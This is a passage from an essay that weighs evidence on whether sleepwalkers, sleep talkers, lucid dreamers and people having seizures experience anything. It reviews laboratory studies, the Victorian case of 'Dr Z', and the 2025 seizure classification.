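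The finding about the hippocampus is also weakened because the researchers inferred activity deep in the brain from electrodes on the scalp. Gibbs, Proserpio and colleagues (2015), in *Sleep-related epileptic behaviors and non-REM-related parasomnias*, note that even caps with many electrodes often cannot detect activity in small, deep structures. Cataldi and colleagues estimate that the region they identified includes the amygdala and neighbouring cortex as well as the hippocampus.

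### A second laboratory, with more sleep-talking

Valomon and colleagues ran a similar study with 22 participants in Wisconsin, using sleep loss and tones to provoke episodes. They divided confusional arousals into simple ones, in which people looked around or partly sat up, and complex ones, in which they did something purposeful. People reported an experience after 33% of the simple arousals, 61% of the complex ones and 56% of the sleep-talking episodes.

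These percentages are safer to use than the paper's counts, which are inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 79 episodes, but its 28 sleep-talking episodes and 54 confusional arousals add up to 82. It also says in one place that all 79 came from non-REM sleep and in another that six came from REM sleep. These errors are too small to explain the gap between simple and complex arousals, but the gap could still depend heavily on a few people, since seven participants had six or seven episodes each.

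People reported more experiences after complex episodes than after simple ones, which we would not expect if elaborate behaviour during sleep usually ran without experience. But they reported nothing after 39% of the complex episodes, so purposeful behaviour with no reported experience was fairly common. One woman said "I'm moving toward you if that makes any sense" and then reported no experience.

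The paper lists what people did alongside what they said about it, and some of the reports closely match the behaviour. A man propped himself up on his elbow, said "Wow" and tapped his leg. He explained that somebody had wanted money he didn't have, and he remembered saying "Wow". A woman who had asked "Is everyone okay?" had been dreaming that something was about to fall on people. Several participants dreamed about the study. One said "three", another said "zero", and both explained that they had been answering one of the experimenters' questions.

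Another man appeared to be cleaning something off his bedsheet. Afterwards he said he had thought there were crumbs and a spider on the bed. In a later episode he moved his arm in the same way but reported no experience. He may have experienced nothing the second time, or he may have seen a spider again and forgotten it. Neither his movements nor his answers can show which happened.

People also said they had been aware of their own behaviour in 15 of the 36 episodes with a reported experience. If those reports are accurate, the unmonitored reading, on which the person experiences something but doesn't notice that they are acting, is wrong for those 15 episodes. However, some people may have worked out what they had been doing from waking up in an odd position. The unmonitored reading could also still be right for many other episodes, such as that of the man in the earlier study who thought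 he had only turned over.

Valomon and colleagues compared recordings of episodes with normal sleep and with wakefulness. During an episode, slow waves were weaker than in normal sleep towards the back of the head, but about as strong at the front. This fits with a partly awake brain. But unlike Cataldi and colleagues, they did not compare episodes with and without experience, so their results don't independently confirm that activity at the back of the cortex distinguishes having an experience from having none.

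### How part of a brain can be asleep

Local sleep, in which some brain regions are asleep while others are awake, also occurs outside sleepwalking. Scientific American describes research on rats that were kept awake for too long. Small groups of their neurons briefly stopped firing, as neurons do in deep sleep, while the rats were still awake. In sleeping people, some regions can behave as though they were awake, especially towards the end of the night.

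Even a standard EEG can sometimes pick up such a mixture during a confusional arousal. In an example from the American Thoracic Society's *Sleep Fragments*, a patient suddenly sat up, spoke unintelligibly and looked around the room in fear. Her slow waves became smaller at the back of her head but continued at the front. A few seconds later she relaxed and went on sleeping.

In *SPECT during sleepwalking*, Bassetti (2000) used a scan that measures blood flow to find out which brain regions are awake when a sleepwalker gets out of bed. Sleepwalkers ordinarily can't be scanned, because they would have to lie still in the machine. But this method uses a weakly radioactive tracer that collects in the brain soon after it is injected, with more going to regions with more blood flow. The tracer then stays in place, so a scan taken hours later still shows the blood flow at the time of the injection.

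One night, a 16-year-old sleepwalker got up with his eyes open and a scared expression while electrodes on his scalp showed deep sleep. The team injected the tracer about half a minute later. Compared with a scan of his own deep sleep, blood flow had increased in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain, and in parts of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. He had less activity in regions involved in planning and judgement than healthy people who were awake. Bassetti called sleepwalking a dissociation between "body sleep and mind sleep".

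A blood-flow scan can't establish that the boy's body was awake while his mind was absent, as that phrase could suggest. A dreaming person may also have poor judgement and little insight, so reduced activity in those regions is compatible with a vivid nightmare, and the boy did look scared. It was also only one scan of one person. Dang-Vu, Zadra and colleagues (2015), in *Sleep Deprivation Reveals Altered Brain Perfusion Patterns in Somnambulism*, later scanned ten sleepwalkers, but during wakefulness and after sleep deprivation, so their scans describe people prone to sleepwalking, not the episodes.

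Electrodes inside the brain are much more precise. Surgeons sometimes implant them in people with severe epilepsy to locate the source of the seizures before an operation. No one would implant them just to study sleepwalking, but Gibbs and colleagues explain that disorders of arousal are common enough that some of these patients happen to have one.

Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of Dissociated Arousal States During NREM Parasomnia*, recorded one confusional arousal in a 20-year-old man with epilepsy, who sat up and spoke briefly. His motor cortex, which sends out commands for movement, and his cingulate cortex showed waking activity. At the same time, slow waves increased in the frontal and parietal association areas, which combine information from different sources. This pattern began before the episode and lasted throughout it. He could therefore move and speak while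 areas that normally help put actions in context were still asleep.

A few years later, Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues (2012) described another recording of a patient with confusional arousals in *Dissociated local arousal states underlying essential clinical features*. They found that the hippocampus and the frontal association cortex were asleep while the motor cortex, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala, which is involved in fear, were awake.

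With the hippocampus asleep, we would expect the patient in that recording to have little or no memory of the episode in the morning, whether he or she had experienced something terrifying or nothing at all. Amnesia in such cases is therefore almost no evidence either way, which makes the argument that sleepwalkers experience nothing because they remember nothing much weaker. A sleeping hippocampus explains why the memory is missing, but it doesn't show that there was an experience to forget.

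The sleeping frontal areas are harder to interpret. Some neuroscientists think that experience depends on the front of the cortex, and they could treat the slow waves there as evidence that the patient experienced nothing. But in Cataldi and colleagues' study, people had larger and steeper frontal slow waves before episodes they later described than before episodes they denied experiencing. These neuroscientists would have to reject the reports or argue that a small amount of frontal activity is enough.

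The recordings from inside the brain come from very few people, all with epilepsy. *Confusional arousals during non-rapid eye movement sleep*, from 2018, added 19 episodes from only five patients. Surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, so each patient's recordings cover only some regions. *Brain localization and morphological changes in NREM parasomnias*, a review published in October 2025, concluded that the cingulate cortex and the very front of the frontal cortex wake up while the rest of the brain sleeps. This fits the earlier findings about the cingulate cortex, but suggests that the frontal lobe is less uniformly asleep than it had seemed. The reviewers also warned that the studies differed too much in their methods and patients to support general conclusions.

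### Whether immediate reports can be trusted

Asking people straight away deals with slow forgetting, but someone is not an ideal witness just after a confusional arousal. They may have been dreaming only before the episode began. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Study shows that adults have dreamlike thoughts during sleepwalking*, the researchers who conducted the 2009 interviews suggested that the short scenes people remember might be the end of a longer, forgotten dream, or something the mind creates just before or during the arousal.

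Some of the recordings support the idea of an earlier dream. When a person's report didn't match their behaviour, Cataldi and colleagues found the difference in brain activity well before the movement but not during it. Perhaps those people had been dreaming, and then sat up and looked around without experiencing anything more. When the report did match the behaviour, the difference continued after the movement began, as expected if the experience was still under way. But the researchers say they had too few episodes to draw firm conclusions about these smaller groups.

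People may also invent an experience to explain why they are sitting up with a racing heart. Cataldi and colleagues themselves suggest a version of this, in which a sudden arousal acts as a danger signal and the brain builds a scene around it if already in a state that allows dreaming. This could explain why so many people described threats and why only two of the 18 reports after tone-triggered episodes contained anything like the tone.

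An invented story is misleading about the episode only if the sleepwalker made it up after the experimenter called their name. If the boy in Bassetti's scan invented a monster as he was getting out of bed, and it frightened him, he experienced something during the episode. All dreams are inventions in this sense.

The brain recordings are some evidence against the idea that people made up their reports when they heard their name. If they had, it would be odd for the back of the cortex to have been more active before they moved. A sceptic could reply that these people were already sleeping more lightly, so they woke more fully and were better at inventing stories. But lighter sleep throughout the brain would not explain the larger slow waves at the front. The sceptic's explanation also fits poorly with the people who had forgotten the content, because they showed similar activity at the back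 but told no story.

The opposite mistake is to deny an experience that did happen, and some of Valomon and colleagues' participants nearly made it. One man, who had pushed something away, given a thumbs up and laughed, first said he had experienced nothing. He began to remember something while describing the episode, but was too confused to say much about it. Another man started to describe what had been there "just before", stopped, and fifteen seconds later could only say he felt there had been something. If the experimenter had spoken to him a little later, he might have said there had been nothing.

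Some of the 11 denials in the 2024 study could therefore have been cases of very fast forgetting. They probably weren't exactly like the cases in which people reported having had an experience they'd forgotten, because the activity at the back of the cortex was different. But that was an average difference between two small groups, so it doesn't show that all 11 people were right.

Interpreting the recordings also depends on reports. The same research group had first linked the back of the cortex with dreaming by repeatedly waking healthy sleepers and comparing their brain activity with what they said. If some of the sleepers who denied dreaming had dreamed and completely forgotten it, the activity would only be a sign that some trace of an experience lasted until they were questioned.

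We have some independent reason to connect these regions with experience, because they include the visual areas of the cortex, which people need for normal sight when awake. It makes sense that someone dreaming of a spider would use them. But visual areas can also process information unconsciously, so activity there doesn't guarantee an experience. I would be more confident that an episode involved experience if the report, the behaviour and the recording all supported that conclusion.

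All of these studies are also limited as evidence about more dramatic cases. None of Cataldi and colleagues' patients left the bed, although their cables would have let them, and the confusional arousals in the 2026 study also took place in bed. Most episodes recorded in laboratories are similarly minor. Baldini and colleagues think patients rarely mention such episodes because the episodes are too short, and involve too little mental activity, to be remembered.

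If experience becomes more common as episodes get longer and more complicated, people who walk through the house may have experiences more often than people who only sit up. But nobody can safely extend a trend from episodes of about half a minute to a drive like Parks's. A long episode might include a continuous dream or only a few separate moments of experience.

Cataldi and colleagues studied only adults, so their results may not apply to children either, although children sleepwalk more often. They cite earlier research in which between 66% and 94% of adult patients could remember at least one experience from an episode, compared with about a third of children. Children may have fewer experiences during episodes, forget more of them, or find them harder to describe.

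## People who answer questions in their sleep

The sleepwalkers in the laboratory studies could describe their experiences only after an episode, and by then some had forgotten them. If sleepers can answer a question while still asleep, they have less time to forget. People also tend to find an answer more convincing evidence of experience than a movement. But sleepers, like people having seizures or under sedation, can give several kinds of answer, and some are much better evidence than others.

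### Three kinds of answer

If a woman asks her sleeping husband whether he locked the door and he mumbles "yes, yes", his reply fits the question, but it would fit hundreds of others too. To give it, he only has to notice that someone is speaking to him and produce a stock phrase, so he may not have understood a word.

Answering a new question correctly takes more than a stock phrase, because the right answer changes with the question. To answer "What is 8 minus 6?", a person has to recognise the words, keep the numbers in mind, subtract one from the other and express the result. Several correct answers are therefore strong evidence of access consciousness, but weaker evidence of experience, since a pocket calculator can also subtract.

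To report one's own state, as in "I'm dreaming" or "I can see a spider", a person needs some access to that state and the ability to describe it truthfully. Such reports are the most direct evidence of experience, but they are also the hardest to check because nobody else can observe the state being described.

### What sleep talkers say

About 66% of people have talked in their sleep at some time and about 6% do so every week, according to *Sleep talking* (Mazzani, 2023). Most find out from somebody else. Popular Science's *Why do we talk in our sleep?* describes sleep talkers as "amnesic or unaware", but these are different explanations, because an amnesic speaker may have experienced the whole conversation and then forgotten it.

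In *What Does the Sleeping Brain Say?* (2017), the Paris sleep specialist Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues analysed 883 episodes of speech and other vocal sounds recorded overnight from 232 adults. Only 15 of the adults were healthy, while 87 had sleepwalking or sleep terrors and 129 had REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams because their muscles don't relax as they normally would.

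Of these vocalisations, 59% were wordless sounds such as mumbles, shouts and laughs. The researchers could understand 3,349 words in the rest, but *Les états hybrides veille-sommeil* (Arnulf, 2025), a lecture on states between waking and sleep, gives a total of more than 8,000, so the exact number is uncertain. The most common word was "no", and about a fifth of clauses contained a negation. People asked questions in 26% of the episodes and used subordinate clauses in 13%. Nearly one clause in ten contained a swear word.

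The sleepers' grammar was largely normal. They left the usual gaps for another speaker, and Arnulf reports that they paused after a question for as long as people do when awake. These recordings are good evidence that sleepers can produce organised speech, but they don't establish that sleepers can understand and answer a real question, because the other speaker was inaudible and presumably imaginary.

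Sleep talkers may only be playing back stored language. *Sleep-Related Declarative Memory Consolidation and Verbal Replay during Sleep Talking* tested one version of this idea in patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who learned texts in the evening. Eleven of them spoke during REM sleep, and judges found a connection between the speech and the texts in only one patient. So the patients were generally not repeating what they had just learned, though they could have been using much older phrases.

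Sleep speech seems to be related to dreams. *The Influence of Sleep Talking on Nocturnal Sleep and Sleep-Dependent Cognitive Processes* cites research in which people's words closely matched the dreams they reported. It also cites evidence that brain activity just before sleep speech resembles that of an awake person preparing to speak. *Discover* describes a looser match, citing studies from the 1970s in which speech and the remembered dream were usually connected, but not always in obvious ways. In a study by Valomon and colleagues, participants reported an experience after 56% of their sleep-talking episodes, so it is plausible that sleep talkers experienced many of the conversations they deny having had and then forgot them.

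### A sleep talker who is sure there was no experience

Some sleep talkers can converse with people who are awake. One of them has argued online that these conversations take place without consciousness, so intelligence doesn't require it. This person's replies are usually related to what the other speaker said, though the advice is worse than what they would give awake. In one recorded conversation, the sleep talker said that a lot of people like Batman and recommended buying stock in him.

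The argument that sleep talkers are unconscious rests on the claim that their conversation is too poor for a conscious person to have produced. It doesn't depend on their failure to remember the conversation, so it avoids the objection that someone who doesn't remember a state can't say what it was like, or that it was like nothing.

But people also reason badly in dreams, where they have plenty of experience. The suggestion about Batman is just the sort of idea that seems sensible to someone who is dreaming. The argument also requires the replies to be both too poor to come from a conscious person and good enough to be a clear case of intelligence. Replies that poor are probably only fitting, which doesn't take much intelligence, while the quality of clearly intelligent replies is no reason to think that the speaker is unconscious.

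The sleep talker also points out that they would never wonder, while asleep, whether they were having experiences. But a toddler can feel a toothache without wondering about it, so a lack of self-reflection doesn't rule out experience. None of this shows that the sleep talker experienced the conversations. Memory can't show whether they did, so it is more useful to test what sleepers can do with a question they haven't heard before.

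### Dreamers who did sums

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Most muscles are paralysed during REM sleep, but the eyes still move, so lucid dreamers can signal to an experimenter by looking left and right in an agreed pattern. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used this to ask sleepers questions. Four teams, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, tested 36 people.

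The American and Dutch teams spoke simple sums aloud, and the sleepers answered with the matching number of eye movements. The German team sent sums in Morse code, using lights or beeps. The French team tested one 20-year-old man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people very sleepy during the day and unusually quick to enter REM sleep. He answered by tensing the muscles he would use to smile or frown. The participants practised while awake but didn't know which questions they would get. In Germany, a computer made up the sums after the person had fallen asleep.

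One American participant, aged 19, had had only two lucid dreams before. He signalled that he was dreaming, and the experimenters asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. They repeated the sum and he answered correctly again. When he woke, he said he had been inside his favourite video game, and he remembered the sum.

The Frenchman dreamed that he was at a party, where he heard the questions as if from a film's narrator. He remembered being unsure what to say when asked whether he spoke Spanish, because he knew a little. He decided on "no" and went back to the party. If his account is accurate, then while dreaming he understood the question, considered his own abilities and chose between two imperfect answers.

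The teams put 158 questions or similar tasks to people who had signalled that they were in a lucid dream. They received 29 correct responses, five wrong ones and 28 that were too unclear to score. The other 96 attempts, more than half, got no response. Only six people gave correct responses, and the Frenchman gave 21 of the 29. For 12 of those, he had to tell apart three French words that he already knew to expect, which is easier than answering a new question.

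The sums are a better test because each had at least four possible answers, so guessing should have produced about three wrong answers for every right one. Of 93 sums, people got eight right and three wrong. The teams also made 379 attempts when the sleepers gave no sign of lucidity, either at the time or after waking, and got only one correct response.

Three sleep experts checked whether people were asleep by classifying the recordings without knowing when the questions came. All three agreed on REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct responses, and at least two did for the other three. But experts classify sleep in 30-second blocks using the whole recording, so they could have missed a small region of the brain that was awake. Konkoly and colleagues accept that sleep, as currently defined, might include such mixtures of sleep and waking.

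The dreamers signalled "I'm dreaming", which is a report of their own state, and their later descriptions generally supported it. Together with their answers to the sums, this signal is strong evidence that they were having experiences and that the questions were part of those experiences. But the sums and yes-or-no questions were not about the dream itself, so nobody was yet describing an experience while having it.

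Some of the dreamers didn't remember the questions, or remembered them wrongly. A German participant correctly answered "4 minus 0" and later recalled it as "4 plus 0". Such cases favour the lost-memory reading, because the person knew they were dreaming, understood somebody in the real world and replied, yet woke soon afterwards without remembering it properly.

Another German participant correctly answered "5 minus 2" without realising they were dreaming. They believed they were lying in the laboratory bed, where a lamp was beeping (the real lamp didn't beep), and afterwards thought the sum had probably been "6 minus 3". So sleepers can answer a new question correctly while being wrong about whether they are awake.

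### Smiling and frowning at words

Lucid dreamers are unusual sleepers, so these results may not apply to everyone else. In *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler task with 27 people with narcolepsy and 21 healthy people who were not lucid dreamers. During daytime naps, the participants heard a real French word or an invented one about every ten seconds. They had to smile three times for one kind and frown three times for the other. Minutes with words alternated with minutes without them.

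The researchers counted a response if they saw at least two muscle contractions in a row. The person scoring the responses did not know what stage of sleep the participant was in or whether a word had just played. The table shows the proportion of ten-second periods with a response, right or wrong, and the median participant's accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

| State | Healthy: with words / without | Healthy: accuracy | Narcolepsy: with words / without | Narcolepsy: accuracy |
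|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8% / 1.5% | 94% | 86.1% / 2.1% | 88% |
| Sleep onset (N1) | 22.2% / 1.5% | 83% | 64.2% / 1.7% | 84% |
| Light sleep (N2) | 4.7% / 1.9% | 85% | 20.3% / 2.2% | 72% |
| Deep sleep (N3) | 0.2% / 0.9% | Not tested | 5.7% / 2.4% | Not tested |
| REM sleep, not lucid | 6.5% / 2.2% | Too few responses | 34.2% / 1.4% | 73% |
| REM sleep, lucid | No lucid dreams | No lucid dreams | 52.7% / 6.0% | 65% |

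Healthy people in light sleep seldom responded, and some of their responses were probably chance twitches, since they made similar movements 1.9% of the time when no word was presented. Their accuracy score also comes from only ten people. Even so, they were right much more often than if they had been guessing. People in both groups took slightly longer to respond to invented words than to real ones, as awake people do.

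The task was harder than giving a fitting reply, because each word was new and the sleeper had to recognise whether it was French. But it was easier than answering a series of new questions, because the question was always the same and participants had started answering it before they fell asleep.

Sleepwalking mostly happens in deep sleep, and in that stage healthy people responded no more often than the background rate. The results are better evidence about ordinary dreamers and light sleepers than about someone like Parks. But Türker and colleagues suggest that their participants may have had brief "local wake events" in part of the brain, and that sleepwalking could be an extreme form of these. Lionel Naccache, one of the researchers, told the Paris Brain Institute that waking and sleep are each "a mosaic of conscious and seemingly unconscious moments".

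### Whether forgotten answers were experienced

The researchers asked participants after each nap whether they remembered doing the task while asleep. When people with narcolepsy had responded during a nap, they remembered the task 75.8% of the time if the nap was lucid but only 15.5% of the time if it was not. None of the healthy participants remembered it.

Correct responses from people who later had no idea they had made them seem to be good evidence for the no-experience reading, but a nap counted as lucid only if the person remembered a lucid dream. Someone who had been lucid and forgotten everything would have ended up in the non-lucid group, so the comparison partly sorts people by how well they remembered the nap. The healthy participants also had a single 100-minute nap, so they may have had to remember a response from more than an hour earlier.

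Türker and colleagues think the non-lucid sleepers were probably conscious of the words but forgot them because their more wakeful moments were too short to leave a memory. They give three main reasons. In the second before a word they responded to, sleepers' brain activity was faster and more complex than before a word they did not respond to, and it resembled that of lucid dreamers. Smiling is an odd response to a word, so it is unlikely to be automatic. Responses also took well over a second, while automatic reactions usually take about a fifth of a second.

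The brain recordings are the best of these reasons, although a more wakeful brain could also process words better unconsciously. The other two are weaker. People had practised smiling and frowning and were doing it as they dozed off, so it may have become a short-lived habit. A sleepy brain might also be slow at everything, including automatic responses. The researchers had further evidence for lucid dreamers, whose brains showed a sustained pattern of activity after each word that also occurs when awake people consciously hear one. They had too few responses from non-lucid sleepers to look for this pattern.

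An older experiment, reported in *Poor recall of eye-movement signals from Stage 2 compared to REM sleep* (2004), used a much shorter delay. Conduit, Crewther and Coleman told people to move their eyes whenever they heard a tone. They played increasingly loud tones during light sleep and REM sleep until the sleeper signalled, then woke the person 90 seconds later. People remembered the tone or their signal less often after light sleep than after REM sleep, and those who usually remembered more dreams also remembered more of the tones.

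People can respond to something in their sleep and have no memory of it a minute and a half later. The link with dream recall suggests that poor memory was at least part of the reason, which favours the view that they experienced the tone and then forgot it. But signalling in response to a tone is very simple, and some sleepers may have done it without consciously hearing anything.

Having an experience during sleep is also different from experiencing the question. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a 2025 review, cites older studies in which people woken from REM sleep reported an experience about 82% of the time, compared with 43% for non-REM sleep. Someone in REM sleep is therefore probably having an experience, whether or not they smile at a word. A person who does smile might hear the word in their dream, or they might be dreaming about a beach and know nothing of the word or the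 smile, which would be close to the unmonitored reading.

Questioning people at the end of a nap can't reliably separate these possibilities. Türker and colleagues suggest adding a second question during sleep, about the sleeper's mental state at that moment. If someone in non-lucid sleep could signal whether they had just heard a word, they would be reporting their experience without having to remember it after waking.

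## A doctor who examined a patient during a seizure

The sleepers who smiled or frowned at words had learned the task before they fell asleep, so they didn't have to work out what to do. A Victorian physician with epilepsy seems to have done something much harder in a state he couldn't remember. He felt a seizure coming on as he was about to examine a patient, and when his memory resumed he had finished the examination and written down a diagnosis. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson published the physician's account in the journal *Brain* in 1888 and called him "Dr Z".

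### The forgotten diagnosis

Dr Z was Arthur Thomas Myers, who worked at a London hospital. Pearce's *Quaerens and the Dreamy States* quotes Myers's description of his first attack, which happened in 1871 while he was waiting for a friend at the foot of a college staircase. His attention suddenly turned to his own state of mind, which felt like a vivid recollection, although he could not say of what. The friend found him a minute or two later, leaning against the wall and looking pale and puzzled. Hughlings Jackson called this kind of experience a "dreamy state" and eventually traced it to the inner part of the temporal lobe, around the hippocampus.

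On a later occasion, a mother brought Dr Z a young patient with lung symptoms. He thought the patient looked ill and asked him to undress on a couch. Dr Z then felt a minor seizure beginning, took out his stethoscope and turned away a little to avoid conversation. His next memory was of sitting at a writing table in the same room, talking to someone else. As his head cleared, he remembered the examination but saw that the patient had gone.

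An hour later Dr Z found him in bed, with a written diagnosis of "pneumonia of the left base", meaning the bottom of the left lung. He gathered from conversation that he had examined the patient, written those words himself and told him to go to bed at once. He examined the patient again and reached the same diagnosis. (Bayne places this second examination on the following day, but Dr Z said it was an hour later.)

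Dr Z first described the earlier diagnosis as "unconscious" and then corrected himself with "or perhaps I should say, unremembered". The first word fits the reading that he had no experience during the seizure, and the second fits the reading that he had experience but lost the memory of it. He evidently saw that he could not tell from his amnesia which was right.

### What he had to do, and how far to believe him

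A doctor who has listened to hundreds of chests probably doesn't need to think about where to put the stethoscope, but the right diagnosis depends on sounds that differ from patient to patient. Dr Z had to notice something abnormal low on the left, connect it with pneumonia, put it into words and give advice that suited the illness. If that is what happened, he had access consciousness of what he heard.

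Examining a patient demands much more than steering a car along a familiar road, but practice may still explain much of it. An experienced doctor might recognise the sound of pneumonia as quickly as a friend's voice, and might advise the patient to go to bed just as quickly. Levy and Bayne's "over-learned scripts" could include such links between a sound, a diagnosis and the usual advice.

He had also begun assessing the patient before the seizure. He knew about the patient's lung symptoms and had noticed that the patient looked ill, so pneumonia was an obvious guess. He could not have guessed its side and position so easily.

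The second examination is a weak check on those details, because Dr Z had already seen the note. A doctor who expects to hear something at the bottom of the left lung is more likely to hear it, and Dr Z did not report asking a colleague for an independent opinion. He also had only indirect evidence of what he had done during the seizure. The mother might have noticed long silences or repeated questions, but his account doesn't include her version.

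According to Pearce, Dr Z's attacks generally lasted no more than ten to fifteen seconds. Examining a chest, writing a note and advising the patient would take several minutes, so either this seizure was unusually long or he did most of the work after it had ended. Hughlings Jackson favoured the second explanation for automatisms in general. He thought a brief seizure disabled the "highest nervous centres", and simpler parts of the nervous system then carried on without their control. The amnesia is equally puzzling either way, but we can't assume that while he worked his brain was in the state that modern recordings show during a seizure.

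The post-mortem doesn't help much. Dr Z died in 1894 from an overdose of chloral, a sedative, and the post-mortem found a small area of damage in his temporal lobe. Accounts differ on which side it was, and *Hughlings Jackson and the role of the entorhinal cortex* (2006) calls the case controversial because the original descriptions of the damage were inadequate.

Still, Dr Z had no obvious reason to invent the episode, and others could read the note. He probably did examine the patient and then forget doing so. We can be less sure that his diagnosis was correct.

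### A seizure that may affect only memory

*An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* suggests that Dr Z may be the first reported case of transient epileptic amnesia, a form of epilepsy whose main symptom is repeated attacks of memory loss. Bouyer and de Toffol (2022), in *Cognitive Assessment Before an Amnesic Seizure in Transient Epileptic Amnesia Syndrome*, list the diagnostic criteria, one of which is that a reliable witness judged the person's other mental functions to be intact during typical attacks.

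*The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia* describes 115 patients, whose attacks typically lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Amnesia was the only sign of epilepsy in 24% of the patients, and 39% had brief periods of unresponsiveness. About half of people with the condition ask the same questions repeatedly during an attack, and some can later recall part of it. It is hard to believe that someone who spends a quarter of an hour asking what is going on, and later remembers some of it, had no experience at the time.

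If Dr Z had this condition, the lost-memory reading is probably right. He would have examined the patient in much the usual way, while his brain failed to store what he was doing. But he would be an unusual case. The condition begins at an average age of 62, and he had his first attack at about 20. His attacks were also usually much too short. One criterion is that other mental functions were intact, and no witness can confirm this because nobody described his behaviour that day.

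### The cyclist who turned back and the boy who said yes

Bayne cites a man who sometimes had seizures while cycling to work. After setting out, he would occasionally find himself riding back home, with no memory of turning around. He must have kept his balance and steered by what he saw.

He had presumably ridden home that way many times, so practised routines could explain most of what he did once he was facing in that direction. The turn is harder to explain. He may have felt unwell and decided to go home, or he may have turned for no reason and then followed the familiar route. In both cases he was no longer acting on his plan to get to work. The cyclist's behaviour was skilful, but it is weaker evidence of thinking than Dr Z's note.

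The third patient, a nine-year-old boy called Ricky, did much less. During a seizure he had a vacant look, and the examiner told him forcefully, four times, to close his eyes, but he didn't. When asked "Ricky, can you hear me?", he promptly answered "yes". The examiner told him twice more to close his eyes, and he still didn't. After the seizure he remembered the command.

His memory is much better evidence than his "yes", which could have been a stock reply. To say afterwards what the examiner had wanted, he must have understood the words at least once while he was failing to obey them. A sceptic could suggest that his brain stored the command without him experiencing it, but we wouldn't normally say that of someone who remembers what another person told them a few minutes ago.

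Someone watching Ricky would have had good reason to think he was unaware of his surroundings. Dr Z, unlike Ricky, remembered nothing, though he may have seemed perfectly normal to the patient's mother.

Bayne calls all of these "absence seizures", including focal seizures, which can last for minutes. Neurologists usually reserve the name for a generalised seizure, which quickly involves both sides of the brain. Generalised absences often last only five to ten seconds, and the person typically stops moving. So even if Dr Z and the cyclist had experiences, we can't conclude that somebody who freezes for a few seconds in a generalised absence has them too.

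### Questions, commands and recall

*Is There a Relation between EEG-Slow Waves and Memory Dysfunction in Epilepsy?* explains that clinicians have two practical ways to assess consciousness during a seizure. They can test whether the patient responds to something, and they can ask later whether the patient remembers it. An examiner might ask a patient to give their name and raise a hand, then ask after the seizure what the instructions were.

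A patient who doesn't answer during a seizure may be unable to speak or to understand speech, and one who doesn't raise a hand may be temporarily unable to move it. This is why the International League Against Epilepsy, the main professional body in the field, recommends testing responsiveness with both spoken and physical tasks. Under its current rules, set out in *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), an answer that comes much more slowly than usual also counts as impaired responsiveness.

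Some abilities are more vulnerable than others. Bayne reports the following order from a review of the research, starting with the ability that seizures are most likely to disrupt:

1. answering questions aloud
2. reading or counting aloud
3. holding items in short-term memory
4. performing simple movements on command

This order shows what is likely across patients, and an individual can depart from it, as Ricky did when he answered a question but did not carry out a simple movement. The order also helps explain why a silent patient may be taking in a good deal. Speech, which people ordinarily use to tell others about their experiences, is the ability most likely to fail.

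Pierre Gloor, the neurologist who described Ricky's seizure, responded to such uneven losses by suggesting that clinicians record what a patient can and can't do and stop asking whether the patient has "lost consciousness". Bayne agrees that this makes sense in a clinic, but he thinks the uneven losses are useful to anyone studying consciousness. They are hard to reconcile with theories on which conscious information is available to all of a person's main abilities at once. Ricky, for example, could remember the command but couldn't use it to close his eyes.

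### Consciousness in the 2025 classification

The League's previous classification, from 2017, divided focal seizures by whether the person was "aware", meaning able to recall the seizure afterwards. Beniczky and colleagues have replaced this with "consciousness", which they define by both awareness (still tested by recall) and responsiveness. If either is impaired in any way, the seizure counts as one with impaired consciousness. *Informed acceptance and perceptions of the 2025 ILAE seizure classification* lists this definition among the most discussed changes.

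Clinicians have good practical reasons for such a rule, since someone who stops responding shouldn't be driving, whatever they may be experiencing. But the rule makes a common argument about seizures circular. If doctors conclude from a patient's amnesia that her consciousness was impaired, their conclusion isn't further evidence that she experienced nothing.

A patient can have what the League calls impaired consciousness and still have experiences, as one of its own examples shows. A woman of 25 has seizures that begin with an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She hears people talking but realises afterwards that she couldn't understand them, and witnesses say she doesn't respond to speech or touch. Beniczky and colleagues classify her seizures as having impaired consciousness, though she plainly has experiences during them and can describe them.

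Another example shows that a person can remain conscious during an automatism. A woman of 28 feels a sensation rising from her stomach, then starts chewing and handling nearby objects. She can respond throughout and remembers the episode afterwards, so her consciousness counts as preserved. Someone who saw only the chewing and fumbling could easily have assumed she was unaware.

Dr Z is a borderline case. He remembered nothing of the examination, so under the general rule his consciousness was impaired. But Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025*, add that if a patient passes one test and fails the other, clinicians should consider whether consciousness was preserved. They give isolated epileptic amnesia as one possible explanation for a missing memory. They also distinguish impaired consciousness from a complete loss of it.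 This guidance gives a doctor no grounds for concluding that Dr Z experienced nothing.

### How a small seizure could affect the whole cortex

A temporal-lobe seizure can start in the hippocampus, which helps explain why it might disrupt memory, but it is less clear why it would stop a person responding. According to *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, 60% to 80% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy have seizures that alter their consciousness.

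Hal Blumenfeld, a neurologist at Yale, and his colleagues have proposed an explanation called the network inhibition hypothesis. As *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* describes it, a seizure in or near the hippocampus suppresses arousal systems deep in the brain that normally help keep the cortex awake. As a result, areas far from the seizure slow down even though it has not spread to them. In the latest version of the hypothesis, the seizure both inhibits the arousal systems directly and deprives them of some of their usual stimulation.

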